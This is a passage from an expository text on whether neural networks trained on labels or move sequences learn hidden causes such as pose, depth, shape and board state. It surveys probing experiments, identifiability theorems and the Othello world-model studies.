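AlexNet has room for the second arrangement. It computes its 1,000 label scores from a layer of 4,096 numbers, h. Each score has the form w·h + b, like the probe for the bag's mass, where each label has its own list of coefficients w. If turning the object shifts h by an amount u, and w·u = 0 for every label, none of the scores change. The 1,000 lists of coefficients cover at most 1,000 independent directions, so h can vary in at least 3,096 others without changing any score. Having this room doesn't mean that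 training puts the pose there. Theorists have worked out conditions under which unlabelled properties survive training.

Researchers have also found units in the top layers of deep networks that respond to orientation but are not selective for complex objects. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that orientation-responsive parts of the monkey's high-level visual cortex are not selective for complex objects either.

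Around 2025, another group trained some networks to name objects in computer-generated scenes and others to estimate only spatial quantities, such as position and pose. The two kinds of network developed very similar internal activity, especially in their early and middle layers. This seems to be partly because the training pictures showed objects in many positions and poses, so a network that only had to name them also learned something about position and pose.

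Classifiers can also name many objects from shape alone, and their higher layers become sensitive to shape in a way that resembles human judgments. A network whose labels depend more on texture than on shape can therefore still contain information about shape.

These probe results show that the network encodes an object's pose, but not whether it uses the pose to name the object. The network might need the pose to recognise a chair from behind, or the pose might not affect the label. Erasing the pose information and counting how many labels change could show which is true.

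### Depth and surface orientation, with and without labels

Position and pose describe the whole object. A harder test is to estimate the distance and orientation of the surface at each pixel. Neither ImageNet labels nor the tasks used in most self-supervised training include these quantities.

*Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) tested how well versions of ResNet-50 could predict the orientation of surfaces in indoor photographs. The researchers froze most of each network and trained the rest on the new task. A network that had first learned ImageNet labels predicted the orientation of 36.1% of pixels to within about 11 degrees. One that had learned to name kinds of places got 41.8%, so the choice of labels made a difference. A network that had learned without labels, by reordering shuffled pieces of pictures, scored about 5 percentage points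 higher than the places network. It had trained on about 100 million pictures, compared with 1.3 million for ImageNet, so the lack of labels may not fully explain its higher score.

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of networks. They froze each network and trained the same kind of probe on several of its layers. DINOv2, a self-supervised network, did best on both depth and surface orientation, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came close. A network trained on ImageNet labels was in the middle, level with networks trained on depth. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, did very badly.

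CLIP's results also show how a probe can mislead. Its orientation estimates for rooms were blurry but looked roughly right, because floors nearly always face up and a probe can learn that with little information from the network. The estimates were clearly wrong for single objects, which El Banani and colleagues showed in many poses.

Training without labels doesn't guarantee good depth estimates either. MAE, a self-supervised network that learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture, produced depth estimates as blurry as CLIP's. A network may be able to fill in much of a picture by continuing nearby patterns, as with the missing patch of road. The best self-supervised networks in the comparison learn mainly by telling pictures apart or by giving matching representations to different views of one picture. El Banani and colleagues call the strength of these networks surprising, since these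 tasks don't obviously require information about depth.

The comparison is also uneven because the researchers used existing networks trained on different pictures. DINOv2 had learned from 142 million pictures, and the label-trained network from a larger version of ImageNet. To isolate the effect of labels, researchers would have to train the same network on the same pictures with and without labels.

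El Banani and colleagues tested whether networks represent an object consistently from different sides, and even the best networks did poorly. They compared each network's internal activity across two pictures to find the same physical point in both. Most networks managed this when the camera had moved only a little, but all of them got worse as it moved further. Stable Diffusion went from among the best to among the worst as the camera moved. It would match one leg of a chair to a different leg in a similar place in the picture. DINOv2 and the label-trained network held up better on objects. So a network can estimate the visible surface well from one photograph and still lack a stable three-dimensional model of the object.

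Newer self-supervised networks have kept improving. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) used a much simpler probe, a single linear layer, to estimate depth in pictures taken from a moving car. The typical error (root mean square) was 2.35 metres for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and 2.46 metres for V-JEPA 2.1, which learns mostly from video. In the depth and orientation tests in *MuM* (2025), DINOv3 also did better than MAE and two networks designed for three-dimensional tasks.

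Some systems now output surface orientation on request, without a probe. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) describes asking image editors to recolour a photograph so that each colour stands for the direction a surface faces. The best editor, FireRed-Image-Edit, was off by 17.7 degrees on average without any training for the task, compared with 20.9 degrees for a system fine-tuned for it. Another editor was off by 67.9 degrees, often because it produced a stylised picture instead of the colour code, so it may still contain the information about orientation.

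Researchers have started to intervene on the activity of the self-supervised networks as well as probe it. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) trains depth probes on DINOv2, MAE and a third network, then uses the probes' coefficients to find and alter the part of the activity that carries depth information.

### The texture finding, re-examined

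The cue-conflict experiment was about the label, and there too the evidence has become less one-sided. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to how Geirhos and colleagues made and showed the hybrids:

- The style transfer copied colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so a "texture" answer may have depended on any of these.
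- It painted the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appeared only once.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about backgrounds. Removing the texture around an object, without changing the object's shape, raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures had. Some of the rise from 22% to 81% may therefore reflect learning to ignore the background.

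Burgert and colleagues also argue that when cues conflict, a network can follow one because it is conspicuous, even if it doesn't need that cue for ordinary pictures. They removed one cue at a time instead. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into square tiles and shuffled them, using 9 tiles to break up the overall outline and 36 to break up local shape as well. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that mostly keeps edges. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on the same 800 photographs. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

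| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A ResNet-50 with basic training loses far more accuracy when small tiles of an image are shuffled than when the image is smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. A BagNet with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, slightly smaller than these tiles, has the right label among its five best guesses for 86.4% of ImageNet pictures. Small patches are therefore enough to predict most labels, but an ordinary ResNet-50 also depends on how they fit together.

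However, shuffling was a stronger treatment than smoothing. Burgert and colleagues measured that smoothing removed about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles removed more than four fifths of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet. The gap between 27.6% and 79.5% therefore overstates how much more the network needs shape than texture. Modern training often cuts out or mixes parts of pictures, so some of the improvement it brings may only reflect familiarity with damaged pictures.

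Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture crowded with bottles as a "bottle texture", even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count much of that as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies more on pieces of an object than on its overall outline.

Burgert and colleagues also trained the same network design on other kinds of images. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images more on texture, probably because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet, they also found that the cues a network uses depend heavily on which cues predict the labels.

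Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the hybrids further in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. People often disagreed when they tried to name the texture in the original test's pictures. Convolutional networks that could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels named the shape for only 4% of the hybrids and the texture for only 21%. So the published preference comes from a minority of answers, unless researchers limit the choice to a few categories. A ratio also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

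The replacement test shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It uses ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each picture scores 1/r, where r is the correct label's place in the network's ranking of all the labels. The average score for each set of pictures measures the network's sensitivity to that cue. By this measure, ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49, close to an even balance, compared with 0.77 on the original hybrids.

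But this test measures how well a network can use each cue when the other is absent, while the hybrids showed which cue determines the label when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues also chose categories and pictures so that both cues would be easy to recognise, which makes a balanced result more likely. Even so, convolutional networks recognised 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes, on average.

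Older networks seem to use an object's overall shape much less than people do. That finding has held up better than the stronger 2018 claim that ImageNet networks recognise textures *rather than* shapes, which no longer looks right.

### Shape preference without depth

Large current networks tend to favour shape. Kim and colleagues found a statistically significant shape preference in every version they tested of DINOv2 and of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. On the original hybrids, however, only one of the three OpenCLIP versions differed clearly from an even balance. In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP's results were closest to people's, as the table shows.

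Captions may be part of the reason. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks trained on a small version of ImageNet still mostly follow texture in hybrid pictures, while networks that also use language during training shift markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that changing the training pictures to imitate the way human vision develops also produces this shift.

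A shape preference is not a reliable sign that a network has learned what objects are like. CLIP resembles people more than any other network in how its labels depend on shape and texture, yet it was among the worst at depth and surface orientation. In these tests, "shape" means outlines and the lines inside them, which lie flat in the picture. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their shape pictures may not capture three-dimensional form. A network can recognise a bus by its outline and contain little usable information about how far away the bus is. DINOv2 has both a shape preference and usable information about depth, so a network can have both, but researchers have to test for each separately.

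## Theorems on when training on labels recovers hidden causes

Probes can read an object's position and pose from networks trained only to name objects. Theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, a network trained on labels must represent hidden causes that the labels don't specify. Their theorems identify which hidden causes a network must represent to predict its labels and which it can discard without losing accuracy. But they describe idealised networks, most of them trained perfectly on unlimited data, so the theorems don't establish what any real classifier has learned.

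In most of the theorems, hidden causes z, a list of d numbers, produce an input x = g(z), where g is the process from causes to pixels (written ψ above). The network computes a representation f(x). The representation is therefore a function of the causes, h(z) = f(g(z)). If h only multiplies z by a fixed invertible matrix, a linear probe can recover every hidden cause exactly. An identifiability theorem limits how complicated h can be once training has succeeded.

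### Why unlabelled data are not enough

In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that the inputs alone can't determine the hidden causes if g can be any nonlinear function. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for methods that try to separate hidden causes without labels.

Two different sets of hidden causes can produce exactly the same photographs. Suppose two hidden causes are independent and each follows the standard bell curve. A plot of many examples is a round cloud, densest in the middle. If each ring of points turns around the centre, with the outer rings turning further than the inner ones, every point stays on its own ring, so the cloud looks the same as before. The points' new coordinates, z′, are also independent, and each follows the standard bell curve.

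If z′ were the real causes, and the process that makes photographs first undid the stirring and then applied g, it would produce the same photographs in the same proportions. A network therefore could not be trained to determine which causes are real from photographs alone, however many it was given. The two sets of causes differ by a swirl, which is not a simple change like a rotation.

The argument also applies to hidden causes that don't follow bell curves. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) restates the general version, in which an invertible change can always turn the hidden causes into independent variables that do. One can therefore convert the causes, rotate or stir them, and convert them back.

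The impossibility result assumes that the network has only the inputs and no bias toward any of the functions that fit them. Either labels or a bias toward simple functions can supply the missing information.

### How class probabilities locate the hidden causes

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that ordinary training on labels can recover the hidden causes up to a linear map. They assume the following:

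- The hidden causes z form a point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions.
- Each class c has a central point v_c on the sphere, and its members cluster around that point with density p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z). A larger κ means a tighter cluster.
- There are at least d + 1 classes, and the differences between their central points cover all d directions.
- The process g is continuous and never turns two different z into the same x.
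- All classes are equally common.
- The network computes d numbers f(x) and then a linear score w_c·f(x) for each class, and training reaches the lowest possible average loss.

Under these assumptions, f(x) = Bz for some invertible matrix B. The theorem rules out the swirl.

The proof uses the standard training loss, *cross-entropy*, which is lowest when the network's probability for each class equals the true probability given the picture. The network's probabilities are proportional to exp(w_c·f(x)). Since the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the true probabilities proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). Dividing the probability of class a by that of class b and taking logarithms gives

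(w_a − w_b)·f(x) = κ (v_a − v_b)·z

The right-hand side measures z along the direction from class b to class a. Comparing d classes with one reference class gives d such equations. Because their directions span the space, the equations have exactly one solution for z, which is a linear function of f(x).

This partly answers the worry that a label carries too little information. An ImageNet label holds at most about 10 bits, but the network outputs a probability for every label, and the correct probabilities vary smoothly with z. A picture with a 60% probability of being labelled "van" and 39% of being labelled "lorry" has different hidden causes from one where those probabilities are 90% and 9%. The network can learn these probabilities because the classes overlap, so similar pictures sometimes have different labels.

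The labels don't need to mean anything to people. Reizinger and colleagues prove nearly the same result for DIET, a self-supervised method that gives each training picture its own label, shared only with altered copies of that picture.

They tested the theorem on simulated data by passing known hidden causes through a randomly chosen invertible network and training a second network on the class labels. The table shows how much of the variation in the true causes a linear formula could recover from the second network's representation. The basic set-up had 5 hidden causes, 100 classes and κ = 10.

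| Change to the basic set-up | Variation recovered (R²) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 10 hidden causes | 97.2% |
| 20 hidden causes | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| 10,000 classes | 99.8% |
| Much tighter clusters (κ = 50) | 65.5% |
| Bell-curve clusters | 99.6% |
| Clusters with heavier tails (Laplace) | 85.4% |

The theorem still applies at κ = 50, because the clusters have no hard edges. But they overlap so little that a network can get close to the lowest possible loss with coarse information about z, and after that the training signal is very weak. Reizinger and colleagues give a similar explanation for the drop at 20 hidden causes. In the DIET version, recovery was extremely poor with 10 classes for 10 or 20 hidden causes, which is fewer classes than the theorem requires.

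They also trained a small ResNet to name objects in standard sets of simple pictures. In one computer-drawn set, a linear probe of its representation estimated object size with a correlation of 0.99 to the true sizes, compared with 0.21 for a linear probe of the pixels. In a set of real photographs, the correlation for horizontal position was 0.83, compared with 0.14 from the pixels. They didn't test an untrained ResNet, so some of the improvement may come from the network's design and not from the labels. They did test untrained versions of two networks trained on ImageNet. Linear probes of the trained networks recovered most annotated properties better than chance.

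### A label for shape and a label for mass

The theorem assumes that every direction in the space of hidden causes distinguishes some of the classes. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, drop this assumption. In their set-up, each label's score is a weighted sum of the hidden causes, and W\* is the matrix of weights. Some causes may have zero weight for every label. If the representation has enough numbers, a perfectly trained network satisfies

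f(x) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\* and Uν(z) = 0

where U is the network's final layer. Az holds exactly the combinations of hidden causes that affect the label probabilities. The other term, ν(z), is activity that the final layer ignores, so it has no effect on the loss. It may hold an accurate copy of the remaining causes, a scrambled version of them, or nothing.

Suppose objects on a conveyor belt vary in roundness s and mass m, both measured from the average. The only label is "ball", and its log-odds are 4s. The network has two internal numbers, and its final layer uses only the first one. These three representations then give the same probabilities for every object:

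| Internal numbers | What happens to mass |
|---|---|
| (4s, m) | The network keeps it, and a linear probe can find it |
| (4s, sin 50m) | The network scrambles it |
| (4s, 0) | The network loses it |

The loss is the same in all three cases, so more photographs labelled "ball" would not help. Whether the network keeps the mass depends on its design, its starting values and the details of training.

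A second label, "needs two people to lift", has log-odds s + 2m, since round objects are harder to grip. For an object with s = 0.5 and m = 1, the two labels have log-odds of 2 and 2.5, or probabilities of 88% and 92%. We can recover the roundness from the first log-odds, as 2/4 = 0.5, and then the mass from the second, as (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1. The network can give both probabilities correctly for all objects only if its representation contains the mass.

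The second label only had to depend on mass in a way that the first label did not; it did not have to name the mass. A second label with log-odds 2s would not have helped.

These theorems assume that different hidden causes always produce different inputs. If the input doesn't reveal a cause, no label can help the network recover it. For example, a still photograph of a bag that may hold cement doesn't reveal the bag's mass, so the network can learn only how often bags that look like it are heavy.

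Zhou and Klindt also describe a case in which all the hidden causes can be recovered even though the labels depend on fewer quantities than there are causes. Suppose there are three causes, the labels depend only on the sums z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃, and only one cause is non-zero in any picture. If the sums are 3 and 0, z₁ must be 3. If they are 0 and 3, z₂ must be 3, and if both are 3, z₃ must be 3. An ordinary linear probe can't recover the causes this way, but a method that searches for solutions with few non-zero causes can, and such a method recovered them almost perfectly in Zhou and Klindt's simulations. Mass still can't be recovered in the example with one label, because changing the mass alone changes neither the log-odds nor the probability.

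A representation can also be too small. If it has fewer dimensions than the label scores have independent directions, the best representation is generally a nonlinear distortion of z. Zhou and Klindt simulated labels that depended on eight directions. With two, four or six dimensions, nonlinear networks predicted the label probabilities better than linear ones. With eight or more, both predicted them almost perfectly.

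### Many tasks and a preference for simple functions

Zhang and colleagues take the other route and assume that the network prefers simple functions. Computers store everything as bits, so they treat each hidden cause as a list of values that are either +1 or −1. One can write any function of such bits as a sum of products. For example, if z₁ is +1 for round objects and z₂ is +1 for heavy ones, "round or heavy" is

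max(z₁, z₂) = ½ + ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ½z₁z₂

The *degree* of a function is the largest number of different bits it multiplies together, which is 2 here. Zhang and colleagues use it to measure complexity.

A network could compute each answer directly from the input, or it could first compute a shared representation and then derive each answer from that. Zhang and colleagues measure the complexity of each design by adding up the degrees of its parts. With one task, the direct design is never more complex, so a preference for simplicity does not favor representing the hidden causes. With many tasks, the shared representation still counts only once, so the shared design is simpler when it lowers the total degree of the parts that derive the answers by more than d².

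This doesn't yet determine which representation the network will share. It could share the true causes (z₁, z₂), or it could share u₁ = z₁ and u₂ = z₁z₂, where u₂ is +1 if the object is both round and heavy or is neither. Both pairs contain the same information, because z₂ = u₁u₂.

| Task | Degree using z | Degree using u |
|---|---|---|
| Is it heavy? | 1 | 2 |
| Is it both round and heavy, or neither? | 2 | 1 |
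| Is it round or heavy? | 2 | 2 |

If the first two tasks are equally common, neither representation has an advantage. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, on average over all possible tasks, every representation that keeps the information is equally complex. But if three tasks out of four are to determine whether the object is heavy, and the fourth is to determine whether it is both or neither, the average degree is 1.25 with z and 1.75 with u. A network that minimises degree will therefore learn z.

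Their main theorem extends this to any number of bits. If low-degree functions of the true causes are even slightly overrepresented among the tasks, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest representation consists of the true causes. Only their order and which value to call +1 remain undetermined. The proof requires a small chance that a task is to predict a single hidden cause directly, though Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this requirement is often unnecessary.

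The theorem therefore assumes, in addition to its assumption about networks, that the tasks people set are mostly simple in terms of the true causes. This is plausible for everyday questions, since people ask whether something is heavy much more often than whether it is either both round and heavy or neither. It is harder to check for the categories in a particular collection of photographs.

Recovering the causes can help a network perform well under new conditions. In another of their theorems, training covers only cases in which at most a certain number of hidden bits are −1, while the test covers all cases. For some tasks that are much simpler in terms of the hidden causes than the input, the simplest direct solution has a mean squared error above 1 in the test, which is worse than always answering 0, since the correct answers are all +1 or −1. A solution based on the true causes makes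 no errors in the test, although both solutions fit the training data perfectly.

What counts as simple depends on the network's *architecture*, the way its units compute and connect. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Simple networks of this kind approximate curves with straight pieces, so they can match x² very closely within the range of their training data but continue in a straight line beyond it. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the ReLUs with units that output either their input or its square, and the new networks continued such curves much more accurately beyond the training range.

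Zhang and colleagues made the same change to a *transformer*, the architecture behind most language models, and trained it to predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects. Both versions had almost no error in training, but the modified one made smaller errors for speeds and sizes outside the training range. Units that compute squares suit the task because the height of a thrown object is a quadratic function of time. They describe these experiments as small demonstrations.

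### Yes-or-no tasks that measure distance

In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) studied a system that gets several noisy observations of an object with D hidden causes. Each task is to say which side of a straight boundary through the space of hidden causes the object is on. They proved that if the boundaries cover all D directions, which takes at least D tasks, any system that gives the correct probability for each answer must contain a best estimate of all the hidden causes. The proof doesn't rely on a preference for simplicity.

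This works because the distance to the boundary can be calculated from the probability. If the noise follows a bell curve, a probability of 84% means the estimate is one standard error from the boundary, and 98% means about two. In a plane, the distances from two crossing boundaries are enough to locate a point. Without noise, the system can always be certain, and its answers show only which side of each boundary the object is on. Noise therefore plays the same role here as overlap between classes in the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues.

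Vafidis and colleagues trained *recurrent networks*, which update their internal activity with each new observation, on objects with two hidden causes. They trained a linear probe on three quarters of the plane of hidden causes and tested it on the remaining quarter. The probe explained 96% of the variation there, compared with 97% when trained on the whole plane. Small transformers also did very well with as few as two tasks.

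More noise during training made the recurrent networks less accurate at their tasks but improved the probe's results in the unfamiliar quarter. With enough noise, training on three tasks gave about the same probe results as training on twelve with less noise. So a network can become less accurate on its labels while its representation of the hidden causes improves.

The theorem requires perfect probabilities, but Vafidis and colleagues also consider imperfect ones. If the errors in different tasks are independent and average to zero, the error in the estimate of the hidden causes shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves the error.

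Vafidis and colleagues' theorem requires far fewer tasks than Zhang and colleagues' theorem, but each boundary must be straight, or nearly straight on the scale of the noise. Zhang and colleagues' theorem allows much more complicated tasks, but it requires an unlimited number of them and a network that finds the simplest solution.

A linear map can still leave the causes mixed, with one unit storing s + m and another s − m. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) shows how to separate them when the hidden causes determine the labels, by requiring the numbers in the representation to be statistically independent of one another. This recovers each cause separately, apart from its order and scale, if there are as many tasks as causes and the true causes are independent and do not follow a bell curve. Bell curves are excluded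 for the same reason as in the impossibility result, because rotating the round cloud leaves its coordinates independent. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues train a network in the usual way and then apply a standard unmixing method to its representation.

### How real labels compare with the assumptions

Theorists disagree about whether labels or hidden causes come first in a labelled dataset. Someone who writes a "7" for a dataset of digits starts with the label and then draws the shape, while an annotator starts with a picture, whose hidden causes influence the choice of label. Reizinger and colleagues assume that the hidden causes vary around a cluster centre for each class, which fits the digit writer better because the class comes first. Ahuja and colleagues consider the opposite order more natural when people label pictures. ImageNet has elements of both, because its creators searched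 for pictures by category name and annotators then checked them.

The order matters because hidden causes that exist before the label may have no influence on it. If every kind of vehicle is equally likely to face left or right, knowing the direction doesn't help name the vehicle. In that case, only Zhou and Klindt's weaker guarantee applies, and it doesn't cover direction.

The number of classes also limits how much of z training is guaranteed to recover. Comparing 1,000 labels gives at most 999 independent measurements of z, so training on ImageNet labels can't guarantee linear recovery of more than 999 directions. That may be enough for one object on a plain background, but a busy street has many objects, each with its own position, speed, shape and mass. Training on Uber's four labels could guarantee recovery of at most three directions, though Uber had a separate tracker for position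 and speed.

The assumption of equal class sizes is less serious. Zhou and Klindt point out that unequal classes only add a constant to each label's score, which the final layer can correct for, though extreme differences in size might interfere with training.

A bigger problem is that the theorems rely on differences in label probabilities to recover hidden causes, and these differences are tiny for the many photographs whose label is nearly certain. ImageNet has about 1,200 training photographs per category. If one type of car photograph is labeled "van" once in 10,000 times and another type once in 100,000 times, then among 1,200 photographs of each type, the chance that even one is labeled "van" is only about one in eight. The network can combine evidence from similar photographs, but which photographs it treats as similar depends on its architecture and training as well as the labels.

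Networks can recover hidden causes despite labelling errors. When Reizinger and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the labels in a simulation with random ones, the network recovered the causes almost as well as before. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because random labels pull the correct probabilities closer together and the logarithmic equation no longer holds exactly. Errors in real datasets are also less random. ImageNet's annotators, for example, tended to accept whatever name they were shown.

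A network can also satisfy a recovery theorem and still rely on a shortcut, because the shortcut may itself be a hidden cause. In the coloured digits of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, for example, colour and shape are both hidden causes of the picture. An ideal network trained on these digits would represent both, but its final layer would give colour more weight, so it would fail the test. The theorems guarantee that the representation contains certain information, but not that the classifier will use the right part of it under new conditions.

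Training on more tasks may not solve this either. The 1/√N improvement that Vafidis and colleagues found depends on independent errors, but if every task uses photographs of cows in pastures, the same misleading background can affect all of them.

Real networks may still represent hidden causes when the theorems do not guarantee it. In the experiments with simple pictures, the networks kept a lot of information about position, even though an object's position does not determine its name.

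### What the behaviour of a capable agent reveals

Some theorems concern *agents*, systems that choose actions to reach goals. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In their set-up, the agent's decisions affect its reward but not the rest of the environment.

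*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) removes that restriction. It considers an agent that can take on many different goals, some of which require long sequences of steps, and that does nearly as well at them as the best possible agent. The paper proves that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, meaning the probability p(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a. The proof requires that the environment have a finite number of states, that the agent be able to get from any state to any other, and that it always see the full current state.

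The reconstruction treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with an unknown probability p. A researcher gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or turn right and then have it open more than k times. A capable robot picks the more likely outcome, so its first turn reveals which one that is. As the researcher raises k, the robot switches from right to left near k = 100p. If it switches at about 70, p is about 0.7.

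Longer goals give better estimates because the proportion of successes varies less over more attempts. The error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the length of the goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that choose partly at random. It also shows that less general agents already contain enough information for a reconstruction.

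These theorems don't apply to an image classifier, which takes no actions and pursues no goals. The 2025 theorem also has little to do with recovering hidden causes from pixels, because its agent already sees the complete state and only has to learn how that state changes. A driving system would have to be competent at a wide range of goals to meet the conditions, not just drive well on familiar routes.

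The reconstruction uses only the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show where the model is inside the agent or whether a simple probe could find it. In principle, the reconstruction would also work on a giant table listing the best action for every state and goal, so behaviour alone doesn't establish a world model as Li and colleagues define it.

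## The Othello network that tracked a board it was never shown

The theorems describe idealised networks, and nobody has a complete list of a photograph's hidden causes to check a real network against. Board games avoid this problem, because a short program can work out the exact board from the moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of Othello moves without ever showing it a board, then searched its internal activity for a representation of the board.

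In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 grid, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out who owns a square usually requires following the game from the start.

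### Legal moves from lists of squares

The network was an eight-layer transformer trained to predict the next square played from the names of the squares played so far, in order. The lists did not include the colours of the discs or which discs had flipped, and the network started with no information about which squares are neighbours.

Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. If k moves are legal and equally likely, the best prediction gives each of them a probability of 1/k and every other square zero. Training therefore rewards the network for finding the legal moves, not for playing well. Which moves are legal depends on the board, so the board is a hidden cause of the data. The researchers trained a second copy on four fifths of about 140,000 championship games, in which players were trying to win.

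The network trained on random games almost always ranked a legal move highest, even in games it had not trained on. It could not have done this by memorising games. When the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate rose only from 0.01% to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for 47% of squares. The table gives the lowest error across layers for a linear probe and for a probe that is a small neural network.

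| Network | Top prediction is illegal | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control for the possibility that a nonlinear probe, which is more powerful than a linear one, might compute the board itself from traces of the moves. Those traces also survive in an untrained network, but there the same kind of probe did little better than a linear one. The trained network must therefore do most of the computation.

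### Changing one square

A probe can't show whether the network uses the board to choose moves, so Li and colleagues intervened. They did it as follows:

1. They gave the network a partial game and chose one square, such as E6, to change from white to black.
2. They took the activity x at the latest move and adjusted it in small steps until the probe reported the altered board B′. Each step was x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's answer is from B′ and α is the size of the step.
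3. They let the next layer run and repeated the adjustment there, because later layers partly restored the old colour from information that the first edit had not reached. The best results came from editing the last five layers.
4. They compared the network's top N predictions with the N moves that are legal on B′, and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out.

Suppose black is to move and three neighbouring squares in a row are empty, white and black. Black can play on the empty square and trap the white disc. If the edit turns the white disc black, that move becomes illegal unless it traps discs in another direction. The edit specifies the colour of the middle disc, but not whether black can play on the empty square. If the prediction for the empty square changes correctly, the network must be using the disc's colour to work out which moves are legal.

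In 1,000 tests on boards that could occur in a real game, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered board. In another 1,000 tests, on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No memorised game leads to such a board, so the network had to combine the edited square with the rest of the position. However, each of these boards was only one square away from a real one, so the tests provide little evidence about boards that differ from real ones in many squares.

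### Why the first linear probes failed

The linear probes had done so badly that Li and colleagues concluded the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. On the same network, the best linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

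Suppose the network stores a number m for a square, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number t, which is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is then black when m and t have the same sign.

| Player to move | Colour of disc | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe can only compute a score of the form a·m + b·t + c. The scores for the two black cases add up to 2c, as do the scores for the two white cases, so no choice of a, b and c can put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it. Separating them requires the product m·t, which only a nonlinear probe can compute.

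A linear probe can still distinguish empty squares from filled ones. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that identified all of those and guessed the colour of the rest would be right for 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76% of squares, which is very close to the black-and-white probe's score. That probe's poor result is therefore about what we would expect if the network stored the board almost perfectly in the other coding.

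Describing an Othello board as "mine" and "yours", rather than by colour as people naturally do, makes legal moves easier to predict because the rule is then the same for both players. A transformer uses *attention heads* to bring in information from earlier positions in the list. Many of the heads in this network also fit this coding, because they took information only from every second move, and so from one player's moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found such heads even in a single-layer transformer.

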